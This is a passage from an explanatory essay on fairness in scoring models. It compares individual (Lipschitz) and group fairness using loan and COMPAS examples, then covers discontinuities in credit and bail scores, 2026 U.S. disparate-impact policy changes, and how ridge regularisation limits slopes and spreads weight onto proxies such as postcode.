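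The second data set came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Small and colleagues divided defendants into four groups by race and sex. Under the coin-toss method, white men with scores from 24 to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. The curves removed the jumps for three groups and changed accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points, sometimes lowering it.

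The straight-line version has a finite slope, but it is still very steep. A black applicant's chance of getting a loan rises from zero at a score of 20.5 to 83% at about 24.2. An applicant who misses out by three points may see little difference between this and a jump. The fourth-order curve is gentler, but it works only when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, because outside that range a higher score can lower an applicant's chance.

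One group in each data set also keeps its jump from no chance to certainty. Hispanic applicants had the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, meaning the score works worst for them there, so they stay on a single cut-off at 30 and get no smoothing. African-American men have a single cut-off in the COMPAS results for the same reason. The Lipschitz condition still fails for these groups. Strictly speaking, equalised individual odds also fails, because a white applicant can have a 50% chance of a loan and a Hispanic applicant cannot.

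The guarantee also depends on the score. The Lipschitz constant of the whole system is at most the curve's constant multiplied by the score's, and Small and colleagues treat the score as a black box whose inputs they cannot see. Suppose an overfitted model gives two nearly identical B applicants scores of 610 and 690. The coin-toss rule gives both a 50% chance, while the straight line gives them 10% and 90%. The smoother rule treats these two people less alike because the flat stretch between the thresholds had kept the error in their scores from affecting the decision.

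### Whether two applicants with 690 are alike

The curve reduces the difference between A and B applicants at 690 but doesn't remove it, and at 640 an A applicant has no chance of a loan while a B applicant has a 40% chance. Small and colleagues exclude such comparisons by assuming that people in different groups are too different to count as similar. In their review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues instead measure similarity only by features other than the protected attribute. By that measure, separate cut-offs for each group treat some very similar applicants differently.

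The review cites theoretical work showing that, under common conditions, the two kinds of fairness are compatible only in trivial cases. It also cites experiments in which improving group fairness made individual fairness worse. It describes a *counterfactual* version of individual fairness, which compares a person with an imaginary copy who differs only in group. The coin-toss rule fails this test because moving the B applicant with 690 into group A would double their chance of a loan. Benítez-Peña and colleagues still want methods that pursue both aims, because treating similar people alike can perpetuate past discrimination if the features or the similarity measure reflect it.

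Binns argues that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle. He thinks a lender should first ask why the groups differ. He imagines a bank whose records show men repaying more often than women. The bank investigates and finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank concludes that these causes are unjust, it has a reason to correct for them, and it can do so through either kind of fairness. If it concludes that the differences come from people's own choices, neither kind of fairness gives it a reason to correct for them.

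| Assumed source of the difference | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare records as they stand | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust records for group before comparing | Demographic parity |

*Equal calibration* means that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group. It allows groups to have different approval rates if they repay at different rates. The two measures in each row of the table are compatible. Combining the individual measure from the first row with the group measure from the second creates a conflict, which Binns argues is really a disagreement about the causes of inequality. The same disagreement can arise between two group criteria. In the dispute over COMPAS, researchers showed that its scores could not have both equal false positive rates and equal calibration.

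This argument is persuasive for comparisons between groups. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a slightly worse record has a weaker complaint if her record understates how reliable she is. But the argument doesn't answer the complaint of a group B applicant who scores 699 and faces a coin toss when another group B applicant who scores 701 does not, because group disadvantage doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't justify the coin toss itself, since half of each group in the example would repay, and the lender randomises in group B only because its score predicts repayment less accurately in group A. A view about injustice might support adding points to everyone's score in one group, but it's hard to see how it could support a lottery for applicants with middling scores.

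Another practical difficulty is that the lender's data may not reveal the source of the difference. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary populations to show this. In one, a person's financial record reflects only whether they will repay, but the groups repay at different rates, so the most accurate score includes an adjustment for group membership, which equalised odds removes. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth, and equalised odds requires the lender to adjust it by group.

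The two populations have identical statistics, including the outcomes, the groups, and the scores before and after correction. In one population, the correction makes the lender treat people with the same financial record alike, but in the other it makes the lender treat equally wealthy people differently. Judging whether the correction helps or harms individual fairness therefore requires knowing how the features relate to repayment.

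### Comparing groups as if they were individuals

The philosopher Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that a group criterion can do the work of individual fairness without a measure of similarity between people. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the trait that the model predicts, such as repaying a loan. *Base rate tracking* requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

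$$\bar h(G_1) - \bar h(G_2) = b(G_1) - b(G_2),$$

where $\bar h$ is a group's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $b$ is its base rate. If 70% of one group and 50% of another would repay, their average scores must be 0.2 apart.

Eva splits this into two requirements, that the gap in scores be no larger than the gap in base rates and that it be no smaller. The first has the form of the Lipschitz condition, with groups in place of people. It resembles the earthmover bound, except that base rates determine how far apart the groups are. He thinks the second matters just as much, since it would be unfair to women if they reoffended much less often than men but received similar predictions.

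He reports a proof, of which he is a co-author, that base rate tracking and equalised odds are incompatible except in trivial cases. A short calculation shows why for approvals. If every group has true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, a group with base rate $b$ has an approval rate of $bt + (1-b)f$. The gap between two groups' approval rates is therefore

$$(t-f)\,\bigl(b(G_1)-b(G_2)\bigr).$$

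With the example's rates of 70% and 20%, the gap in approvals is half the gap in base rates. The two gaps match only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The clash therefore comes from Eva's lower limit, since equalised odds always meets the upper one.

His main argument for group criteria is that base rates can be calculated, whereas nobody has a principled way to measure how similar individuals are. A second model trained to find out which features matter for the prediction would need its own fairness test. That test can't be the Lipschitz condition, because applying it already requires knowing which features matter. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features.

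Eva compares the two approaches on six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and her co-authors wanted their Lipschitz condition to catch. He finds base rate tracking no worse on four, including open discrimination and *redlining*, which means denying services to districts where a minority lives. Used alone, it does worse on the other two, because a lender can swap the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group without changing the group's average. A firm might use such swaps to build up a bad record for a group or to reject a token member of the majority. Eva answers that the Lipschitz condition catches them only if someone supplies a similarity measure, that a single swap may not wrong the group as a whole, and that other group criteria would reveal swaps on a large scale.

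The coin-toss rule is a harder case for Eva. It gives the two groups in the example equal approval rates, false positive rates, false negative rates and overall error rates, which are the four standard group criteria he lists. If each person's chance of approval is treated as their score, the rule also satisfies base rate tracking, because the groups' base rates are equal too. It fails calibration, since 70 of the 90 A applicants who are certain of a loan would repay, compared with 50 of the 55 in group B. But that failure doesn't show that B applicants on either side of 600 or 700 get very different chances. Eva presents base rate tracking as necessary but not sufficient for fairness, so the example doesn't refute that criterion, but it does count against his further claim that group criteria diagnose unfairness at least as well as individual ones.

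### Evidence that one applicant can bring

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, distinguish the two ideas by the evidence needed to prove a violation. In their example, a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. This suggests that the university made a mistake, but the applicant has a much better case for unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades.

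On this account, whenever individual fairness is violated, the treatment of a small set of people is enough to prove it, regardless of how everyone else was treated. For the Lipschitz condition, two people are enough, such as the B applicants with scores of 699 and 701. No small set can prove a violation of equalised odds, because any handful of decisions could belong to a larger population in which the error rates are equal. An applicant would therefore need the lender's records to make the case.

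They also want a fairness criterion to identify who has been harmed. A violation of the Lipschitz condition shows only that two people's treatment differs too much, which doesn't help a court or a person seeking a remedy. If the criterion also identifies the worse-off person in each comparison, an auditor can measure how the harm is distributed across subgroups and still point to the individual cases behind the total.

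In the loan example, an auditor could compare applicants who have the same score but belong to different groups. Between 650 and 700, 35 members of group B have a 50% chance of a loan, while group A applicants with the same scores are certain to get one. Between 600 and 650, 32 members of group A have no chance, while group B applicants have a 50% chance. Of these applicants, 25 of the 35 in group B would repay, compared with 12 of the 32 in group A. Group B applicants who would repay are therefore treated worse than their counterparts about twice as often as those in group A, even though both groups have a true positive rate of 70%. This count treats applicants with equal scores as similar even when they belong to different groups. If the auditor assumed, as Small and colleagues do, that members of different groups are never similar, none of the 67 cases would count, and only applicants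 just below a cut-off in their own group would have a complaint.

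## Credit limits and bail scores that turn on a small difference

Police arrest two neighbours on the same day for the same nonviolent crime. Alex and Barbara are the same age, race and sex, and both recently held the same kind of job with the same employer. Alex moved into her home seven months ago, and Barbara moved into hers six months ago. Ohio's pretrial scoring tool gives each of them 2 points for being unemployed, but it gives Barbara a third point for having moved in the past six months. A total of 0 to 2 means low risk and 3 to 5 means medium risk, so a court might release Alex automatically and hold Barbara in jail.

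Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022), in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, use this invented pair to isolate a complaint that the usual criticisms of algorithms don't cover. The tool's rules are public, and the two women don't differ in any protected attribute. Seventeen California counties used the tool in 2017, and its label can matter a good deal. A state law, which a referendum stopped from taking effect, would generally have required the release of low-risk defendants before their first hearing but permitted the detention of medium-risk ones.

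Barbara gets an extra point because the tool simplifies, not because it overfits. It is little more than a checklist, which turns time at an address into a yes-or-no question and the total score into a risk level. People who moved recently may well be riskier on average, but someone who moved six months ago is hardly typical of them. A more detailed model that counted months would probably put Alex and Barbara closer together.

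### Deciding what counts as small

To find such cases, Bambauer and colleagues suggest comparing the difference in an input, $\Delta x$, with the difference in the outcome, $\Delta y$. An auditor flags a pair of people if

$$\frac{|\Delta x|}{|\Delta y|} < r,$$

where $r$ is the smallest acceptable ratio. This is the Lipschitz condition turned upside down, because a pair passes when the outcomes differ by at most $1/r$ times the difference in the input. With $r = 2$, for example, each extra dollar of income may change a credit limit by at most 50 cents. If one dollar of income changes the limit by $5,000, the ratio is 0.0002 and the auditor flags it.

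Whether a difference counts as small depends on the units. A household that goes from $20,000 to $30,000 a year moves from the 14th to the 23rd percentile of American incomes. One that goes from $200,000 to $300,000 gains ten times as many dollars but moves only from the 91st to the 96th. Percentiles can also mislead if people fall into separate clusters, since two people on either side of a gap may have similar ranks without being much alike.

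Yes-or-no inputs are harder still, because the change is always from 0 to 1. An insurer can sensibly give heavy weight to whether a traveller plans to go scuba diving, but whether a loan applicant typed the form in capital letters seems trivial. An auditor can't distinguish these cases by arithmetic. Bambauer and colleagues propose that the audit flag every yes-or-no input with a large effect and that people decide which ones are trivial. The test therefore still needs a judgement about who is similar, as the 2012 proposal did.

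### Five causes of a jump

The worked example is a bank that uses an applicant's age, income and number of social media followers to decide on credit cards. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Different versions of it illustrate five causes of jumps.

| Cause | Small change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical decision | One dollar less income, or one follower fewer | No card instead of a regular card |
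| Categorical input | One dollar less income, just below $50,000 | Credit limit falls from $5,011.50 to $11.50 |
| Nonlinearity | A slightly lower weighted sum on a steep curve | A much lower credit limit |
| Overfitting | One more follower | $1,000 more credit |
| Real discontinuity | A red car instead of another colour | The bank may not offer a card |

Only one of the five is overfitting, and regularisation affects each of them differently.

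The first jump comes from a threshold. The applicant is 30, earns $50,000 and has 10,000 followers, which is just enough to qualify for a card. Smoothing the score would still leave a jump in the decision, as with any cut-off.

The second version of the model includes income only as whether it is at least $50,000. Meeting this threshold adds $5,000 of credit, while age and followers together add just $11.50. A penalty on large weights would shrink the jump, but it would also reduce the overall effect of income on the credit limit. Putting the actual income back into the model is a better remedy, and it makes the model more detailed rather than simpler.

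In the third version, the bank feeds the weighted sum $s$ through an S-shaped curve, which is common in neural networks. With an invented maximum limit of $10,000, the formula could be

$$\text{limit} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + e^{-k(s - s_0)}},$$

where $s_0$ is the midpoint and $k$ controls the steepness. The steepest slope is $2{,}500k$ dollars per point. If $k$ is 0.01, one point changes the limit by at most about $25, but if $k$ is 1, a point near the midpoint changes it by nearly $2,500. Regularisation can help here, because multiplying all the weights by a number has the same effect on steepness as multiplying $k$ by it, so a penalty on large weights flattens the curve. The flatter curve predicts better only if the real risk changes gradually too.

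In the overfitted version, the bank's social media data are new and cover only its wealthy clients. The model finds a strong link between followers and credit limits that doesn't hold for other customers. Even in this case, regularisation may not be enough. If the link holds among all the wealthy clients, a penalty on complexity is unlikely to remove it, and a test on more wealthy clients won't reveal that it fails for others, so the bank needs data from ordinary customers.

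The last cause is a real jump in people's circumstances. Americans generally qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65. A lender may have good reason to give poorer borrowers a lower score just before that birthday, when a medical crisis could ruin them, than just after it. Someone in their forties may also be more likely to leave work to care for a parent who is 63 than for one who is 66 and has access to rehabilitation through Medicare. A model could pick up this pattern long before anyone thought of the explanation.

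### Which jumps should go

Bambauer and colleagues conclude that engineers should remove jumps that come from error, and note that engineers already do this routinely. In 2019, data scientists at the software company Palantir told Zarsky that good practice was to look for jumps and smooth them out whenever possible, including through regularisation. But when jumps predict well, Bambauer and colleagues want firms to detect and examine them, not smooth them automatically.

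An auditor can plot the model's output for one applicant while varying a single input and holding the others fixed. A sudden jump in the curve is a warning sign. Because related inputs don't change together, the plot can include implausible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. An auditor can also search for the smallest change to an applicant's inputs that would reverse the decision.

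The firm can then simulate removing a jump and measure how many more mistakes the model makes and which groups they affect. Bambauer and colleagues suggest doing this with the training data or later feedback. Training data would be a poor choice for finding overfitting, because a jump that the model learned from chance patterns in those data will appear to improve accuracy on them. The firm needs to test on people who were not in the training data.

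Testing a model's jumps on new people separates errors from useful predictions only if the recorded outcome is the one that matters. In the red-car example, the bank's records confirm that owners of red cars tend to have lower credit limits. But earlier lenders set those limits, and they may have disliked showy applicants who were just as likely to repay. The model would then be accurately predicting the lenders' prejudice. Bail tools that use a defendant's age at first arrest to predict another arrest have a similar problem. People in a heavily policed neighbourhood are more likely to be arrested both as teenagers and later, so a jump in the score at a certain age may predict arrests better than crimes.

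### Proportion, fine distinctions and accuracy

Some people would object even to a jump that predicts well. In 2019 a husband found that the credit limit on his Apple Card was twenty times his wife's, although they filed a joint tax return and she had the higher credit score. New York's financial regulator found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact, and suggested other possible reasons, such as a mortgage in only one spouse's name. Bambauer and colleagues ask whether the couple would still have a complaint if the only reason were that he spent somewhat more on the card. To separate this question from sex discrimination, they imagine the same gap between the spouses in a same-sex couple.

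The complaint would then be that the difference in treatment is out of proportion to the difference between the people. If one employee works 5% more hours than another, a 20% difference in pay seems more than the extra work deserves. This reasoning applies less well to things people can't control, such as their age. It is also unclear why fairness should require strict proportionality. American criminal law mostly requires that less serious conduct receive less punishment, without fixing how much less.

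Bambauer and colleagues also point out that calling a difference small assumes we already know how much it matters. If a seemingly minor genetic marker reliably predicts a serious illness, doctors should use it even before anyone understands why. That is a good reason to be open to surprising patterns, but it does little to defend the Ohio tool. The tool's score jumps between a move six months ago and one seven months ago because of where the designers drew the line, which is no reason to think the more recent mover is much riskier.

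Another objection is that a system can judge people too finely, which Bambauer and colleagues call *hyperselectivity*. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of not properly telling customers that it might cut their credit limits if they used their cards at places such as pawn shops, massage parlours and billiard halls. If any purchase might reduce their credit, people may become anxious about ordinary choices. A simpler system would sort people by a few important factors and treat everyone in each class the same.

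But sorting people into a few classes, as the Ohio tool does, creates jumps at the boundaries, and Barbara is just over one of them. Adding detail would make her treatment more proportionate but would also mean judging her more finely, so a designer who accepts both objections has to choose between them.

People can also exploit a jump if they control the input. According to a much-repeated story, which Bambauer and colleagues suspect is an urban legend, lenders treat people who buy felt pads for their furniture as better credit risks. Anyone who learned of this rule could buy the pads before applying for a loan. The purchase would then predict repayment less well, and people who hadn't heard of the rule would be at a disadvantage. This objection applies even to an accurate jump, but not to a jump at age 65, because people can't change their age.

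But smoothing can make a model less accurate. Suppose that, because of Medicare, 6% of a lender's 65-year-old borrowers default, compared with 10% of its 64-year-old borrowers. A smoothed model might estimate the risk at 8% for both ages, even though their actual risks still differ. If the lender refuses anyone above 7%, it will now turn away 65-year-olds whom the original model would rightly have approved. If it refuses only people above 9%, it will lend to 64-year-olds whom it would have refused before.

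Removing jumps can also harm some groups more than others. Some jumps hurt a minority, but others identify members of a minority who are better risks than their other features suggest. Removing those would widen the gap between groups. Bambauer and colleagues are most willing to accept automatic correction when a jump disadvantages a protected group and nobody can explain it. The lender may then lose some accuracy, but only by giving up a pattern it can't explain.

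### Graduated bail conditions

A court can sometimes keep an accurate score and smooth the decisions it bases on that score. The COMPAS tool scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. It also reported that white defendants who reoffended were about twice as likely as black ones to have received a low-risk score.

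That analysis divided the scale into low risk and everything above it. Bambauer and colleagues consider what would happen if courts did the same, releasing everyone who scored 3 or lower and detaining everyone else. A slightly more serious past charge could then move someone from release to jail. They suggest judges instead use a series of responses, ranging from simple release, through monitoring and different amounts of bail, to detention. ProPublica quoted a trainer of judges who said the risk factors were more useful for setting probation conditions than for deciding whether to send someone to prison.

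With four equally spaced responses, crossing a boundary would make a third as much difference to a defendant as going from release to detention. More people would be near a boundary, because there would be three instead of one, but which side they were on would matter less. The court would also avoid the lotteries in the 2012 proposal, because the treatment itself would vary by degree.

Bambauer and colleagues also expect graduated responses to reduce the racial bias in errors, but whether they do depends on how the scores are distributed. If many black defendants who won't reoffend score 4 and many similar white defendants score 3, replacing detention with monitoring at 4 will narrow the gap in treatment. If those scores are instead mostly 3 and 1 respectively, the original rule releases both groups, and a graduated scheme that starts monitoring at 3 would introduce a gap.

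When a decision allows intermediate outcomes, they can be easy to add. For instance, a card company could add levels between its ordinary and VIP credit limits without changing how it predicts repayment. This isn't possible for some decisions, such as which of two candidates gets a job.

### A straight line through the salaries

American employment law has a practical example of a test for jumps. In its 2000 guidance on pay, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, said that "a very slight difference in experience would not justify a significant compensation disparity."

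In one of the guidance's examples, Jones, a worker from a racial minority, earns $8,000 less than Smith, the most similar white employee. The employer explains that Jones has less experience and a lower performance rating. But among the employer's white workers, an extra year of experience, an extra rating point, or both come with at most $3,000 more in pay. The guidance extends this pattern in a straight line to estimate what a white worker with Jones's record would earn. It presumes the remaining $5,000 is discriminatory unless the employer can give a specific explanation.

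This avoids one difficulty with the Lipschitz condition, because nobody has to decide independently how much a year of experience should be worth. The employer's treatment of its white workers sets that value. But if the employer paid all its workers too little for experience, the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

The guidance also allowed many jumps. The agency first asked whether workers met the minimum qualifications and belonged to the same pool of comparable jobs. A history professor and a political scientist with similar records might fall into different pools, in which case the straight-line test wouldn't apply to the gap between them. The agency was concerned with a jump only if it seemed to disadvantage a protected group. If Jones had been white too, the same $8,000 gap would not have suggested race discrimination.

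### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in 2026

The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The comparison of Jones with Smith is evidence of disparate treatment because it suggests that a white worker with the same record would have earned more. *Disparate impact* means harming a protected group disproportionately through a rule that looks neutral, without an adequate justification. A lender that relied heavily on purchases of furniture pads could cause disparate impact if shops in minority neighbourhoods seldom stocked them, even if the lender had never thought about race.

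Disparate treatment is closer to individual fairness, and disparate impact is closer to group fairness, but neither doctrine covers Alex and Barbara, who belong to the same groups. Barbara might argue that the state had treated her arbitrarily, which the Constitution forbids. A rejected card applicant would find it harder to challenge the decision, because American law mostly doesn't require private decisions to be accurate.

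The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. If a lender sets separate thresholds by race to equalise error rates, as in the correction by Hardt and colleagues, it treats people differently because of race and risks a disparate treatment claim. Removing a jump from the model carries less of this risk, because the lender still applies the same rule to every applicant.

Both kinds of claim remain available in employment cases in 2026. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress explicitly banned it in 1991 by amending Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. Scott (2026), a Democratic congressman, reminded the EEOC's chair of this history in a January letter. The agency has nevertheless been withdrawing its guidance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that a proposal to rescind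 the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

Those guidelines contain the *four-fifths rule*, which treats a hiring rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 75%, which is below the threshold. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that withdrawing the guidelines would leave Title VII unchanged, so workers and state agencies could still bring claims. Employers would lose a safe harbour for hiring tests they had validated under the guidelines. According to another firm, Seyfarth, the EEOC has also voted to propose ending its workforce demographic reports. Ending them would make group disparities harder to find.

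The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on April 22, 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes this as the first time the agency has taken that position in the Act's nearly fifty years. The agency adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed it. The rule took effect on July 21.

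The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, and the CFPB argues that these words don't refer to the effects of a lender's actions (KPMG, 2026). Disparate treatment remains illegal. Greenberg Traurig cautioned in May that courts might not accept the agency's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the CFPB's rule in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule.

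If the rule survives, an applicant who loses credit because of an unexplained jump that mainly hurts one race will have to show disparate treatment to have a claim under the Act. Lenders must still give the principal reasons for a refusal, but that may not help much, since they can cite "income" without disclosing that the applicant was one dollar short.

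## An overfitted loan model, regularised for accuracy and then for fairness

Bambauer and colleagues describe five causes of a jump, and overfitting is the one that regularisation ought to fix best. For example, a lender might have data on only seven past borrowers, who earned between $40,000 and $46,000 a year, in steps of $1,000. All of them repaid except the one earning $43,000, who defaulted after an illness that had nothing to do with income.

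The lender's first model finds the past borrower whose income is nearest to a new applicant's and copies that borrower's result, with 1 for repaying and 0 for defaulting. An applicant on $43,000 scores 0, while applicants on $42,000 and $44,000 score 1. The score flips at $42,500 and $43,500, halfway between the incomes of two past borrowers, so a difference of a couple of dollars in income can change whether someone gets a loan.

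### Averaging the five nearest borrowers

The lender can regularise this model by averaging the results of the five nearest borrowers. For an applicant on $43,000, these are the borrowers on $41,000 to $45,000. Four of the five repaid, so the score is 0.8. The five borrowers nearest to $42,000 and the five nearest to $44,000 each include the same single default, so applicants on all three incomes now score 0.8.

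In a longer, evenly spaced row of borrowers, moving an applicant up one step replaces one of the five borrowers in the average, so the score changes by at most 1/5, whatever the pattern of defaults. If the lender averages $k$ borrowers, the limit is $1/k$.

Small jumps remain between the steps. If the row ran from $30,000 to $56,000 with the same single default, an applicant just below $40,500 would score 1 and an applicant just above it would score 0.8. The lender can remove these jumps by giving nearer borrowers more weight. If a borrower's weight falls in a straight line from 1 at the applicant's own income to zero $3,000 away, the score slopes down from 1 at $40,000 to about 0.67 at $43,000 and back up to 1 at $46,000. An extra dollar then never changes the score by more than about 0.0001, which makes this the only version that meets a Lipschitz condition in dollars.

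To see how each model predicts for new people, the lender can leave out one borrower at a time, predict that person's result from the other six, and add up the squared errors. (If two borrowers are equally near, this calculation averages them.)

| Model | Error on the seven borrowers | Error when each is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest borrower | 0 | 1.50 |
| Average the five nearest | 0.88 | 1.24 |
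| Average everyone, ignoring income | 0.86 | 1.17 |

The copying model predicts every past borrower correctly but does worst on new ones. Averaging predicts new borrowers better and also treats people with similar incomes more alike. This is the best case for regularisation as a route to fairness, but it holds only because income is the sole feature and the default by the borrower earning $43,000 was an accident.

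### How a penalty on weights limits the slope

Lenders with many features often regularise by penalising large weights. A linear model gives an applicant with features $x$ the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds a constant. *Ridge regression* chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $y_i$ is a past borrower's result and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any two applicants,

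$$|f(x) - f(x')| = |w \cdot (x - x')| \le \|w\| \, \|x - x'\|.$$

The length of the weight vector, $\|w\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and it becomes an equality when two applicants differ exactly in the direction of $w$, so $\|w\|$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. With weights of 0.3 and 0.4, $\|w\|$ is 0.5, and two applicants who are 0.1 apart can differ in score by at most 0.05. A stronger ridge penalty shortens the vector and lowers this limit.

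The distance in this bound is the straight-line distance between two lists of features, so it depends on the units. If the lender records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the weight on income becomes a thousand times smaller and the penalty hardly affects it. Engineers usually avoid this by rescaling every feature to have the same spread. This is sensible for prediction, but it also means they are choosing a similarity measure without considering fairness.

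A similar bound holds for *kernel models*, which can fit curves. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a formula for how alike two applicants are, and the model's score is a weighted sum of the applicant's likeness to past borrowers, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$. The usual penalty limits the model's *norm*, given by

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j).$$

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives a two-line proof that

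$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\| \, d_k(x,x'), \quad \text{where } d_k(x,x') = \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

We can prove this bound by writing the difference between the two scores as the inner product of $f$ with the difference between two kernel functions, then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again. If the kernel is $x \cdot x'$, the norm is the length of the weight vector and $d_k$ is the straight-line distance, so the bound for linear models is a special case.

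Fiedler also points out that the kernel's distance is essentially unrelated to any existing measure on the inputs. Under the common Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma$ set to $1,000, two applicants whose incomes differ by $1,000 are about 0.89 apart, while two whose incomes differ by either $10,000 or $100,000 are about 1.41 apart. A regulator would be unlikely to choose this as a similarity measure for loans.

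The same reasoning extends to neural networks. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats a network as a kernel model, though engineers can only approximate its norm. The distance between two applicants then depends on the kernel's internal features. In every case, the penalty limits how sharply the score changes between applicants whom the model represents as similar.

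### Two applicants on $43,000 with different postcodes

Suppose the lender adds postcode to the averaging model, and applicants from the south of the city lose 0.3 from their scores. Postcode is irrelevant to repayment. The curve of score against income is as smooth as before, but at a threshold of 0.6 the lender now approves a northern applicant on $43,000, who scores 0.8, and refuses a southern applicant on the same income, who scores 0.5.

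If the similarity measure ignores postcode, the distance between these two applicants is zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires them to get the same score, however large the constant is. But if the model codes north as 1 and south as 0, the applicants are one unit apart in its features, and a weight of 0.3 looks fairly small.

A stronger penalty would shrink the useful weights as well as the deduction. If it shrank them all in proportion, cutting the deduction from 0.3 to 0.03 would also remove nine tenths of the effect of the applicant's debts. The penalty also would not remove a deduction that came from the prejudices of earlier loan officers, if those prejudices had affected thousands of their decisions.

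### A ridge penalty shares weight with a proxy

The ridge penalty can also produce the 0.3 deduction without any prejudice in the data. Suppose, ignoring income, that having savings really does predict repayment, and that in the lender's past data every borrower with savings happened to live in the north and every borrower without savings in the south. The postcode then exactly duplicates the savings feature.

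Suppose the data support a score of 0.8 for northern savers and 0.2 for southerners without savings. The lender can reach these scores with any weights on savings and living in the north that add up to 0.6. All of these weights fit the past data equally well, so the penalty decides between them. Putting the full weight on savings gives a penalty of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, while an even split gives $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, so ridge regression produces the even split. (It also pulls the total slightly below 0.6, which this calculation ignores.) A new applicant who has savings but lives in the south then scores 0.5, and the lender refuses the loan.

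The model with the even split is smoother as measured by its Lipschitz constant, the length of its weight vector, which is 0.42 instead of 0.6. But it gives different scores to two savers who differ only in postcode, while the steeper model gives them the same score.

Kremers (2024), in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*, contrasts this well-known behaviour with the *lasso*, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 0.6 for every split, so the lasso gives no reason to prefer savings to postcode either. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the two penalties. Strongly correlated features then tend to enter or leave the model together, which they present as an advantage. This helps a scientist who wants to find every measurement linked to a disease, but it means that a lender's model tends to include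 a relevant feature's proxies along with the feature itself.

Real proxies are rarely exact copies, so take a postcode that has a correlation of 0.9 with savings. Only savings affect repayment, with a true weight of 1, and both features have the same spread. If data are plentiful and $\lambda$ multiplies a penalty added to the average squared error, the ridge weights are

$$w_{\text{savings}} = \frac{1 + \lambda - r^2}{(1+\lambda)^2 - r^2}, \qquad w_{\text{postcode}} = \frac{\lambda r}{(1+\lambda)^2 - r^2},$$

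where $r$ is the correlation.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on savings | Weight on postcode | Postcode weight as a share of savings weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 76% |

Without a penalty, the model gives the postcode no weight. Regularisation gives it some, and a stronger penalty increases that weight relative to the weight on savings. But dropping the penalty isn't safe, because with little data an unregularised model estimates the weights of correlated features very badly and may give the postcode a large weight by chance. Deleting the postcode would solve the problem only if no other feature carried the same information.

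*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared models with and without a tuned ridge-type penalty and found that the penalty changed fairness measures by less than 0.5% in most cases. Lasso-type penalties sometimes widened disparities, particularly when subgroups in the data differed greatly in size. These results don't cover how models treat pairs of similar people, but they give little support to the idea that ordinary regularisation makes a model fairer as a side effect.

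### When the drop at $43,000 is real

The default on $43,000 might reflect a real pattern. Suppose a lender has a thousand borrowers at each income, and 80% of those on $42,000 or less repaid, compared with 20% of those on $43,000 or more, perhaps because a housing subsidy ends between the two incomes. Averaging over the five nearest incomes gives a score of 0.56 at $42,000 and 0.44 at $43,000.

As in the Medicare example, smoothing the model leaves some people worse off. With a threshold of 0.6, the lender refuses everyone on $42,000, although four out of five would repay.

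Averaging across the drop would increase errors on new applicants, so a lender that regularises only for accuracy would choose a lighter penalty and keep the drop. Regularisation for accuracy therefore tends to remove jumps that don't help prediction and keep those that do, whether or not they are fair.

### Learning which differences should not matter

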